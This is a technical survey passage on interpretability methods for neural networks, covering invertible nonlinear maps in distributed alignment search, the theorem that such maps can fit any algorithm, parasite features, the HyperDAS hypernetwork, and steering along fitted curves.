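Kernel erasure had trouble turning its edited features back into an activation. An invertible neural network avoids this problem because each of its steps has an exact inverse. It can therefore replace the rotation in DAS and swap variables that a network stores in products or along curves. However, as the first section noted, an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They also trained invertible networks as maps for language models with random weights, and the interventions worked perfectly. But on names absent from training, the intervention failed for a model with random weights and still worked for a trained one.

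### Splitting, adding and subtracting

Most network layers can lose information. ReLU, for example, turns both −1 and −2 into 0. A *reversible residual network* (RevNet), which Gomez and colleagues introduced in 2017 to save memory during training, avoids this by changing only half of the vector at a time. If a and b are the two halves, one layer computes

a ← a + F(b)

b ← b + G(a)

where the second line uses the new a. F and G can be any functions, such as small neural networks, and do not need inverses of their own. To undo the layer, we subtract in the opposite order:

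b ← b − G(a)

a ← a − F(b)

Each subtraction works because the half that F or G takes as input is still available. A *normalizing flow*, an invertible network usually used to model probability distributions, often has similar layers that also multiply one half by a nonzero function of the other. Dividing by that function undoes the multiplication. The map (h₁h₂, h₂) from the first section is a step of this kind, except that its multiplier h₂ can be zero.

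For the four states of the product code, addition is enough. Two RevNet layers, with one coordinate in each half, can compute

1. y₁ = h₁ − h₂
2. y₂ = h₂ + y₁²
3. z₁ = y₁ + 2 ReLU(y₂ − 3)
4. z₂ = y₂ − 2z₁

| Activation (h₁, h₂) | Meaning | After step 2 (y₁, y₂) | After step 4 (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | true | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | true | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| (1, −1) | false | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |
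| (−1, 1) | false | (−2, 5) | (2, 1) |

The new coordinate z₁ is 0 for true and 2 for false, and z₂ equals h₂. Take (1, 1) as the base and (1, −1) as the source. Swapping in the source's z₁ changes the base's new coordinates from (0, 1) to (2, 1). Now we undo the four steps:

- y₂ = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5
- y₁ = 2 − 2 ReLU(5 − 3) = −2
- h₂ = 5 − (−2)² = 1
- h₁ = −2 + 1 = −1

The result, (−1, 1), is a natural activation that means false, as it should. The swap succeeds for all sixteen pairs of base and source, because every combination of z₁ and z₂ belongs to one of the four natural states. The best linear swap of one coordinate succeeds for only twelve.

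In practice, gradient descent finds F and G. The swap formula from the first section and the DAS training loss stay the same, with the RevNet as φ. The researcher still chooses in advance how many of the new coordinates to swap.

The same kind of map can also be used for steering. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) gives the edit as

h ← f⁻¹(f(h) + Σᵢ αᵢeᵢ)

where f is the invertible map, eᵢ is a vector of length one along the i-th new coordinate, and αᵢ is the strength of the edit. If f is linear, this adds the same vector to every activation. With the RevNet above, adding 2 to z₁ moves (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, −1). These are steps in opposite directions, and no single steering vector takes both true states to natural states that mean false.

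### Why any algorithm fits

Because φ is invertible, it loses no information, and the network behaves normally when nothing is swapped. This guarantees very little about what happens after a swap. A swap combines coordinates from two inputs, and often no natural activation has that combination. The inverse map can send it to any activation not already paired with other coordinates, including one that makes the network produce the desired answer. So φ⁻¹ and the network's remaining layers can together compute things the network never computes by itself.

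Sutter and colleagues turned this into a theorem with five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This holds for text and digital images.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes it the network's top choice, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
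5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an invertible map with an IIA of 100 percent.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. For example, if the inputs are numbered and a layer has two neurons, φ can send the activation for input n to the new coordinates (n, n), so either coordinate identifies the input. If the base is input 3 and the source is input 1, swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3). No input has these coordinates, but they identify both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's counterfactual output. We then define φ⁻¹(1, 3) as some activation that makes the network produce this output. Assumption 3 guarantees that one exists, and because networks are continuous, nearby activations work too. There are uncountably many of these and only countably many pairs of inputs, so every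 pair can have its own activation and the map stays one-to-one. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and extends the map to the rest of the activation space.

The assumed spare neuron keeps a record of the base when the swap overwrites another coordinate. The network is also assumed to solve the task, because swapping an input with itself leaves its output unchanged, and that output has to be correct.

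The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. Two inputs would have the same activation only if some weight took one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that value. The third can fail when a model has too few dimensions to make every token in its vocabulary the top choice, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

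The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that gradient descent can find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the constructed map as a form of extreme overfitting. The small RevNet above has a milder version of this problem. It works perfectly on the four natural states, but if the base is (1, 0.9) instead of (1, 1), swapping in "false" gives about (1.27, 2.69), which still means true.

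### Small networks that compare objects

To see what trained maps do, Sutter and colleagues used a task from Geiger and colleagues in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99 percent accurate. They tested three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. The second computes only the left pair's equality as a separate step. The third copies the exact value of the first object and does everything else in a single step.

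They also compared three kinds of map. The identity map swaps individual neurons selected by a greedy search. The linear map is the rotation used in ordinary DAS. The nonlinear map is a ten-layer RevNet.

The identity map generally had the lowest IIA. With the linear map, the IIA of both equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With the RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The drop with the linear map is therefore not enough to conclude that the network has merged the separate equalities into its answer by the third layer.

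The most flexible RevNets also reached more than 80 percent on networks with random weights, where guessing would give 50 percent. These networks have not learned to compare anything, so much of the behavior must come from the map. The theorem doesn't strictly cover untrained networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task. That assumption matters when an intervention changes nothing, for example when the base and source are the same input, but a random sample of pairs will almost never include such an intervention.

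The last algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed at about 50 percent accuracy with every map, although a perfect map should exist if the theorem's assumptions hold. Sutter and colleagues compared 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation, which suggests that the activations still contain the information. A RevNet trained on 1,000 examples reached more than 99 percent accuracy on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million never got above 55 percent even on its own training data. It seems to have had too little capacity for such a complicated map.

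The distances between activations may explain this. In the third layer, the closest activations that agreed on both equalities were about 45 times closer together than the closest ones that didn't. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The network brings inputs with the same equalities close together, so a map that recovers the exact first object has to magnify very small differences. The RevNet's limited capacity was useful here because it ruled out an algorithm that the network was unlikely to use. But it did not rule out the equality algorithms on untrained networks, so limited capacity alone is not a reliable safeguard.

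### Networks built to use a known algorithm

Nobody knew for certain which algorithm the network used in these experiments, so Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a particular one. The task is to compute (A and B) or (B and C), where A, B and C are equalities. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then combines them with "or". Another computes "A or C", then combines it with B using "and". Both always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate variables.

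The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in fixed groups of neurons in its second layer, and another network to do the same for the second algorithm. Then they froze both networks and tested both algorithms on each.

With a linear map, the algorithm each network had learned reached essentially perfect IIA in that layer. The other algorithm reached only about 75 percent in the first network and about 65 percent in the second. With the RevNet, both algorithms reached almost the same IIA.

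This may be the clearest evidence against relying on IIA with a flexible map, because here one of the two answers is known to be wrong. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, since the training placed each variable in its own neurons, where a linear map can easily find it. If a network had stored the same variables in a nonlinear code, the linear map might have rejected the correct algorithm.

### Language models with random weights

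The next experiments used *indirect object identification*. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In this example the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name. If we replace this value with ABAB from another sentence, the answer should change to the second name, "Kristi".

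Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They intervened in the middle layer and swapped half of the new coordinates. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but RevNets could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. With random weights, the IIA was perfect at every size. Training lowered the IIA for the two smaller models. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

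They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the results depended heavily on the depth of the map:

- A RevNet with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training.
- One with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000.
- RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training.
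- The linear map roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to a perfect IIA only at the end.

The depth that a map needs may therefore be more informative than the IIA of a single deep map. A shallow map becomes sufficient as the model learns the task, which suggests that training makes the variable easier to reach. But the depth at which a map succeeds also depends on how well the map is trained. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed almost flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. If the researchers had stopped at 5,000 steps, they might have concluded that no alignment existed. When they repeated the experiment with five versions of the largest model, they also found no alignment for one version that had learned the task, and they suspect that the map was poorly trained.

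### New names

In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, so a map could learn something about each name and reuse it in the test. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in the two sets.

| Model with 410 million parameters | Names shared between sets | New names in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, RevNet | perfect | no alignment found |
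| Trained, RevNet | perfect | perfect |
| Trained, linear map | nearly perfect | reasonably high |

They say in their discussion that the map fails to generalize to new names, but their detailed results show that this happened only with random weights. This makes sense if the map for the untrained model had memorized how to produce particular names. A trained model already has a general way of retrieving a name from the sentence, so the map only has to influence which name it retrieves. In this test, generalization to new names distinguished a trained model from an untrained one when ordinary IIA could not.

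Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should be central to this kind of analysis. They also note that their maps for untrained models generalized to new sentences with familiar names, which the theorem does not explain. The strength of a generalization test depends on what is new in the test data, and new sentences alone were clearly not enough here.

### Would a simpler map be safe?

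Sutter and colleagues call the choice between a map that is too weak and one that is too strong the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and know of no principled way to resolve it. They recommend deciding case by case. Researchers can use a linear map if they have good reasons to expect a linear code, and otherwise have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes and proposed several measures, including control tasks and the number of bits needed to describe the probe and its errors, but never settled on one.

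The linear map's IIA followed the Pythia model's accuracy most closely. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this suggests a linear code, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so this map too may have learned part of the task.

Their later paper, *Parasite Features*, gives a stronger reason not to treat linear maps as safe. Besides the carry variable in arithmetic addition, it tests a rule that no competent model of English should follow: the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman. All the subjects in the test sentences were singular. As with the carry variable, mixing two coordinates after a rotation was enough to find a "variable" in Pythia-1B that made the verb follow the subject's gender, and it worked on held-out sentences.

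A single adding step is enough to produce this effect. Suppose one coordinate d is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and another coordinate s makes the verb plural when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−1, −2), and the same phrase with "woman" has (1, −2), so both take a singular verb. Now let

φ(d, s) = (d, s − 2d)

The man's new coordinates are (−1, 0) and the woman's are (1, −4). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives the activation (1, 2). The model never uses gender to choose a verb, but it now predicts "are" because the map has turned a difference in gender into a change in number.

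The paper proves that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the two classes of input, another direction controls the output, and the activations within each class are similar enough. In the example, the map doubles any variation in d within a class and adds it to s, so too much variation could change the verb by accident. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The researchers also made the sentiment of a model's output depend on whether a sentence was about food or entertainment.

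Such a map can work on new inputs because the two directions it combines are both general. Trying new names or sentences is therefore a good test for a lookup table but may well miss a parasite feature. To find one, the researchers moved test prompts to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each point. For the gender rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

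### Restricting the map by theory

Another response is to set a stricter standard for a match than a high IIA. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a definition that divides a network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for unused variables. For each algorithm variable, a function maps the corresponding block to the variable's value. The algorithm must then predict the effects of interventions on whole blocks.

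This could be a stricter test than IIA, which only uses values that the network computes on some other input. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues also covers only such values. Its lookup table assigns a meaning to the coordinates (1, 3), but not necessarily to (1.5, 3). Testing values between those of natural inputs might therefore expose some artificial maps, although it would also take the network further from its normal activations.

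The 2026 paper also uses the fact that a one-to-one change of coordinates preserves a causal model exactly, as long as one translates the interventions too. An abstraction of the original network therefore carries over to the new coordinates. So we cannot identify the meaningful coordinates from invertibility alone, and a theory that restricts the map needs a further assumption about how networks store information.

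One such assumption is a fixed geometry. *Roots for Verbs*, the abstract of a talk at Heidelberg University, describes a nonlinear version of DAS that works in hyperbolic space, a curved space often used to represent trees. The method moves an activation part of the way toward another along a geodesic instead of replacing coordinates. It is intended for syntax, where tree structures are common, so there is a reason to limit the map to this geometry.

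In small networks, researchers can also look for independent evidence of a nonlinear code before fitting a map. *solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring*, a forum post, analyzes a five-layer network that predicts eight yes/no features of a text. At the second hidden layer, linear probes could read seven of the features but were at chance for "country". The network had combined "country" with "food" by exclusive or, which is the product code with different labels. A version of DAS then found a single nonlinear coordinate that flipped the network's output when patched. The flip alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons above, but the post also gives a specific account of the code.

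### Nonlinear featurizers in a shared benchmark

One part of a community competition in 2025 compared nonlinear versions of DAS with the original on larger models (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Each entry was a *featurizer*, an alignment map together with its inverse, and the organizers scored it by IIA on held-out data from the benchmark *MIB*. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this part.

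Their nonlinear featurizer adds a small neural network to DAS. It multiplies the features x by a matrix, applies a smooth version of ReLU called GeLU, multiplies by a second matrix, and uses tanh to squash the results into the range from −1 to 1:

x̂ = tanh(W_d GeLU(W_u x))

Their simpler "orthogonal" featurizer applies only the tanh. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. Each entry gives the average over layers, with the best layer's result in parentheses.

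| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer token in a multiple-choice question | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

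The gains are large for facts about cities, averaging 8 to 12 points, but small for multiple-choice questions, where DAS already did well and there were only 110 training examples. Results for the smaller model Qwen 2.5 0.5B were similar, with gains of at most four points. There was no gain for the carry variable, even with 34,400 training examples. The team submitted nothing for indirect object identification, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Sutter and colleagues.

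Extra flexibility does not seem to explain the gains. The orthogonal featurizer did as well as the nonlinear one on cities, although it has no additional network, and Arad and colleagues state that the nonlinear featurizer uses its additional network only during training. If the map used in the test is close to linear, the gains may come from easier training, and DAS may have failed to find the best directions. The objection of Sutter and colleagues would then apply less to these results than to those of a deep RevNet, but the results would also be weaker evidence for a nonlinear code.

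Arad and colleagues ask for more controls to show that the featurizer has found a variable already in the model rather than learned to compute it on its own. Hirlimann and colleagues' featurizers could be tested as Sutter and colleagues did with names, using a Llama model with random weights and cities that are not in the training data. If the featurizers did well on the trained model and poorly on the untrained one, that would rule out simple memorization, but a parasite feature could still pass the test.

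## HyperDAS: a hypernetwork that chooses where and what to swap

Unlike a RevNet, HyperDAS keeps the linear swap of DAS, but it uses a second neural network to choose which tokens and which subspace to swap for each pair of prompts. This second network is a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the settings of another procedure, usually the weights of another network (*Hypencoder Revisited*, 2026). *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one to look for facts in Llama 3 8B, such as a city's country, and scored about nine points higher than a version of DAS. But the hypernetwork has access to both prompts, so it might compute the answer itself instead of finding where the model stores it.

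### From a description to a swap

With ordinary DAS, researchers must test each token position separately or guess the right one. For facts about a city or a person, they usually use the last token of the name. HyperDAS evaluates all positions in a chosen layer together.

Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna is in", the source prompt is "I love Paris", and we want to swap the country so that the model answers "France". HyperDAS does this in four steps.

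1. A transformer with eight blocks encodes a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", as a vector e. Its blocks also attend to Llama's activations on both prompts, at every layer.
2. HyperDAS uses e to compute a weight G(b, c) for each pair of a base token b and a source token c. Each base token also has a weight G(b, 0) for staying unchanged, and its weights add up to 1. Ideally, "nna", the last token of "Vienna", gets all its weight from "Paris", and the other base tokens stay unchanged.
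3. A small network turns e into a vector v, which determines the subspace.
4. HyperDAS swaps this subspace at the chosen tokens.

During training, a base token can receive a mixture of several source activations:

h̃_b = G(b, 0) h_b + Σ_c G(b, c) h′_c

To choose the subspace, HyperDAS starts from a matrix R′ of k orthogonal directions, as in ordinary DAS, that is the same for all prompts. A Householder reflection then changes them:

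H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

R = R′H

Householder Pseudo-Rotation reflects the activation, whereas HyperDAS reflects the directions along which it swaps. For example, if R′ = (1, 0) and v = (1, −1), then H exchanges the two coordinates and R = (0, 1), so HyperDAS swaps h₂ instead of h₁. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of R still have length one and meet at right angles. Finally, HyperDAS performs the linear swap from the first section, with the mixture h̃_b as the source.

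### A linear swap with a nonlinear choice

Once HyperDAS has chosen the tokens and R, the swap is linear. The method's expressivity comes from that choice, which depends nonlinearly on the description and both prompts.

Suppose the base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (2, 0). Swapping along a direction at angle θ gives

(1 + cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

At 45 degrees the result is (1, 1), and at −45 degrees it is (1, −1). The two activations have the same second coordinate, but the swap can set it to 1 or −1. Ordinary DAS must use the same direction for every pair of prompts. A hypernetwork can choose between the two directions after reading the prompts, so it can add its own information to the second coordinate.

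At θ = 0, the swap copies the whole source activation, even though it uses only one direction. Copying the whole activation would also give the right truth value for all sixteen pairs in the product code, without isolating the variable. Sun and colleagues say that HyperDAS can succeed only if the concept has a linear code. That is reasonable to expect if each concept has one fixed subspace, but not if the subspace can change with the prompts.

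The reflection limits this freedom. It leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, so with k = 128, the size used in the main experiments, at least 127 of the subspace's 128 dimensions stay the same. The subspaces for two concepts, such as country and language, share at least 126 dimensions. HyperDAS therefore has to separate concepts through very few directions or through its choice of tokens. However, one free direction is enough for the problem in the example.

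### Measuring whether a swap changes only one fact

HyperDAS uses the *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs.

Suppose we want a swap to change only the continent of Paris, with "Tokyo is a large city" as the source. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The *Cause score* is the share of swaps that give the targeted attribute its source value. The *Isolation score* is the share of swaps that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. The *Disentangle score* is the average of the two.

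An intervention that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation score of 100, so its Disentangle score is 50. Copying the whole activation scored only about 40 on Llama 2 7B. A perfect score may be impossible because some attributes depend on each other. Huang and colleagues could not fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, with any of five supervised methods.

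Ordinary DAS trains only for the Cause score. Huang and colleagues added a loss that penalizes changes to other attributes and called the result multi-task DAS (MDAS). This raised the Disentangle score from 57.3 to 65.6 on new prompts and from 56.5 to 60.1 on new entities. HyperDAS also trains both on examples where the answer should change and on examples where it should stay the same. The correct output is the source's value if the description matches the attribute that the base prompt asks about, and the original answer if it doesn't.

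### Results on Llama 3 8B

The table compares MDAS with HyperDAS, in percent, with a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity.

| Entity type | Cause, MDAS | Cause, HyperDAS | Isolation, MDAS | Isolation, HyperDAS | Disentangle, MDAS | Disentangle, HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 56 | 71 | 78 | 94 | 67 | 82 |
| Nobel laureates | 56 | 55 | 94 | 95 | 75 | 75 |
| Occupations | 51 | 50 | 88 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
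| Physical objects | 85 | 93 | 98 | 97 | 91 | 95 |
| Verbs | 74 | 93 | 80 | 99 | 77 | 96 |

The average Disentangle score rose from 76.0 to 84.7, mostly because of cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS was no better at changing the targeted attribute. A single hypernetwork for all five types averaged 81.7 (the paper prints 80.7, which doesn't match its individual scores). One epoch of training on a city's country took about 2.4 times as much computation as with MDAS.

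The comparison doesn't show whether HyperDAS found better subspaces or just better positions. MDAS edited only the last token of each name, while HyperDAS edited several tokens in 53 percent of cases. Sun and colleagues did not test MDAS at the positions that HyperDAS chose.

The HyperDAS paper also tests the method on cities with parts removed. Without attention to Llama's activations, the vector v depends only on the description, so each description has one fixed subspace. The Cause score fell only from 70.8 to 68.2, and the Isolation score fell from 93.9 to 83.9. HyperDAS can therefore change most of the answers without adapting the subspace to the prompts, although its choice of tokens still depended on the prompts.

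The researchers also tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096. In the *RAVEL* experiments, larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Isolation score, since they transfer more attributes at once. When HyperDAS had to copy the whole activation, it apparently learned to leave nearly everything unchanged, with a Cause score of 0.8 and an Isolation score of 97.4.

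The vectors v clustered by attribute, with latitude and longitude especially close together. Sun and colleagues take the clusters as a sign that HyperDAS learns a different subspace for each attribute. But the hypernetwork computes v from a description of the attribute, so the vectors would probably cluster somewhat whatever Llama's activations look like.

### Which shortcuts the safeguards close

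Sun and colleagues recognized that a method as powerful as HyperDAS might add information to the model instead of finding information already there, so they took several precautions.

**Masking the question.** If the base prompt asks for Vienna's country and the description says "latitude", the correct output is the original answer. In training, HyperDAS learned to compare the question with the description and do nothing when they differed, which gives perfect isolation without finding a subspace for latitude. The researchers therefore hid the base prompt's mention of the attribute, and every token after it, from HyperDAS. Llama processes tokens from left to right, so the activations at earlier tokens contain no information about the hidden words. The earlier words can still give a clue, since "People in Paris", for example, is more likely to introduce a question about language than one about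 latitude.

The mask also leaves the source prompt visible to the hypernetwork. If the question and the description match, the correct answer is the source city's country, which Llama's activations for "Paris" contain. The hypernetwork could read "France" from those activations and choose a direction that pushes the output toward "France". The test without attention to the activations suggests that HyperDAS does not depend much on this shortcut, but the mask does not prevent it.

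**Pairing tokens one to one.** In testing, HyperDAS keeps a pair of tokens only if its weight is the highest for both the base token and the source token. This prevents it from blending many activations or copying one activation to many places. Training prepares for this with a sparsity loss, which penalizes a source token when its weights over all base tokens add up to more than 1. Without this penalty, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source's name into most of the base prompt. With too strong a penalty, it blended all the source activations. With weighted mixtures, both versions had Disentangle scores of about 94, as did a version with a moderate penalty, but the first two failed when each token could have only one partner. A high score with mixtures is therefore weak evidence that HyperDAS has found the right tokens.

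HyperDAS can still choose a position because an edit there has the desired effect, even if the model doesn't store the concept there. In layer 15 it mostly edited the names. In layer 29 it often edited punctuation in JSON prompts, where models were not previously known to store such attributes. The model may in fact store them there, or the edit may affect the output by an unusual route.

For city names with three tokens, HyperDAS usually read the concept from the last token but wrote it to the second-last. If a token stores the concept, one would expect to be able to do both at that token. A symmetric version, which treats base and source tokens alike, scored slightly better on cities, at 84, but only 63 on verbs. A single symmetric hypernetwork trained for all types averaged 54.8, little better than doing nothing.

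**Keeping the directions orthogonal.** Because the directions are orthogonal, the swap can't stretch or skew the activation the way the maps in *Parasite Features* do. After one-to-one pairing, it also can't move an activation further than its distance from the source activation. A short move can still have an unnatural effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who traced the inflated effects of learned swaps to the training loss, also prove that for small changes, the effects of swapping orthogonal parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, they trained a DAS direction with cross-entropy on *RAVEL*'s city-to-language task. On all 100 test pairs, swapping it just before the output had a larger effect than copying the whole activation. They did not test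 HyperDAS, but it also uses cross-entropy. Its scores measure only whether the answer is right, so they would not reveal such an excess.

Freezing Llama's weights stops training from changing how Llama itself answers, but the hypernetwork can still learn facts about the entities. The test prompts were new, but the training data included all 3,552 cities in *RAVEL*, so HyperDAS could have memorized which country each city is in. New prompts alone cannot rule this out, as Sutter and colleagues found with familiar names. *RAVEL*'s separate test with new entities would be more informative, as would training HyperDAS on a Llama model with random weights. Researchers could also plant a pathway in a network and test whether HyperDAS finds it.

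### Labels and steering

HyperDAS automates the search for positions, but researchers still have to supply the correct answer for each pair of prompts. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, object that such methods require researchers to specify a complete algorithm before studying the model. In their method, researchers write down only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. The target answers come from the model's own answers, including wrong ones. The method learns a linear subspace, and on the benchmark *MIB* it did about as well as supervised training with the same amount of data.

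Other hypernetworks produce steering vectors and need no source prompt. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) simplified HyperDAS into *HyperSteer*, a network that reads an instruction, such as to answer in C++ syntax, and outputs a vector to add at every token. They trained it on about 16,000 instructions from AxBench, a benchmark that scores text from 0 to 2 for following the instruction, answering the prompt and being fluent. On new instructions for Gemma 2 2B, HyperSteer scored 0.608, lower than the score from putting the instruction in the prompt. A version that could not read the prompt or its activations scored 0.373. Like the large steering network of Jin and colleagues, HyperSteer trains on the desired text, so its success is weak evidence about how Gemma represents these concepts. *HyperTransport* (2026) uses a similar approach to control the style of generated images.

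Jin and colleagues point out that HyperSteer still takes only one step, while their own network takes three. When limited to one step, their network's score fell from 1.015 to 0.837, so the extra steps explain only part of its advantage over HyperSteer.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on prompts in four languages other than English. HyperSteer expressed the requested concepts as strongly as in English, but its answers were less relevant and less fluent, and it kept 57 percent of its overall improvement in English. The network of Jin and colleagues kept 43 percent of its improvement, and prompting kept all of its own. On both models tested, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects.

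## Steering along fitted curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages

HyperDAS learns what to swap by training on the answers the swap should produce. A simpler method, which needs no such training, works for variables with a natural order, such as weekdays or ages. It averages the activations for each value, fits a smooth curve through the averages, and steers along the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried this in Llama 3.1 8B and got more natural outputs than with straight-line steering. Because the curve is fitted to ordinary activations rather than to the desired answers, the method has little capacity to compute the answers itself. But the curve passes through the average activation for every answer by construction, so it is unsurprising that the model gives those answers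 in order. Researchers have since questioned whether the points between the averages represent anything.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. The days are then 51.4 degrees apart, so if Monday is at 0 degrees, Thursday is at 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the center. The midpoint along the arc is on the circle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The table gives the distance from each midpoint to the seven days.

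| Distance to | Straight midpoint | Arc midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Sunday, Friday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |

The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is almost as close to Saturday as to Monday, so it hardly distinguishes the days. The midpoint of the arc is clearly near Tuesday and Wednesday, as expected.

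### Fitting the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues asked the model four kinds of question. The answer is a weekday ("What day is two days after Monday?"), a month, a letter one or two places further on in the alphabet, or the age of someone a few years older than Alice. For each question, they recorded the activation after layer 28 of 32 at the last token, just before the model answers. The method then has four steps.

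1. Reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count toward Wednesday.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve that consists of cubic polynomials joined end to end, so that it passes exactly through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open one for letters and ages.
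4. During a new run, replace the activation's 64 PCA coordinates with a point on the curve and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Let s(u) be the point on the curve at coordinate u. To steer from a value at u₀ to one at u₁, the method moves t from 0 to 1 in

s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

The straight-line alternative averages the activations h₀ and h₁ themselves:

(1 − t)h₀ + th₁

For letters and ages, the researchers set u to the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months, they compute u from the activations, as the angle in the plane of the first two principal components. The calendar order around the circle is therefore a finding about the model, unlike the alphabetical order along the letter curve, which the researchers imposed.

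### Scoring how natural an output is

An intervention can produce the right answer with an odd distribution over the alternatives. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues reduce each output to a short list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. They compare two such lists, p and q, by the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

A distribution that puts all its probability on Monday is at distance 1, the maximum, from one that puts it all on Tuesday, and at distance 0.54 from an even split between the two days. Taking the square root of each probability places every distribution on a sphere, where the researchers can fit curves much as they do for activations. They average the model's ordinary outputs for each answer and fit a second spline through these averages. This output curve represents natural behavior on the task.

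The energy score measures how far a steered run departs from it. At each of 50 points along the steering path, the researchers find the nearest distribution q on the output curve and compute

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero if p equals q. The energy is the sum over the 50 points. For example, suppose the model is always certain of its answer and the output curve leads directly from each day to the next. An even split between Monday and Tuesday then lies on the curve and adds nothing to the energy. An even split between Monday and Thursday adds 0.35.

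The score does not check the order of the outputs, so a path that visited the days in random order could still have low energy. It also relies on an output curve interpolated between a few averages, so an even split between Monday and Tuesday counts as natural even if the model never produces one on an ordinary question.

### Results on the four tasks

The researchers steered between up to 50 pairs of values per task and averaged over 16 prompts. Lower energy is better.

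| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve reduced the energy by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Each energy is a sum over 50 points, so the straight line's average for weekdays is only 0.019 per point, a small departure. For ages it is 0.27, not far below the 0.35 of the Monday–Thursday split. The curve's advantage therefore matters much more for ages than for weekdays, though an average can hide larger departures near the middle of a path.

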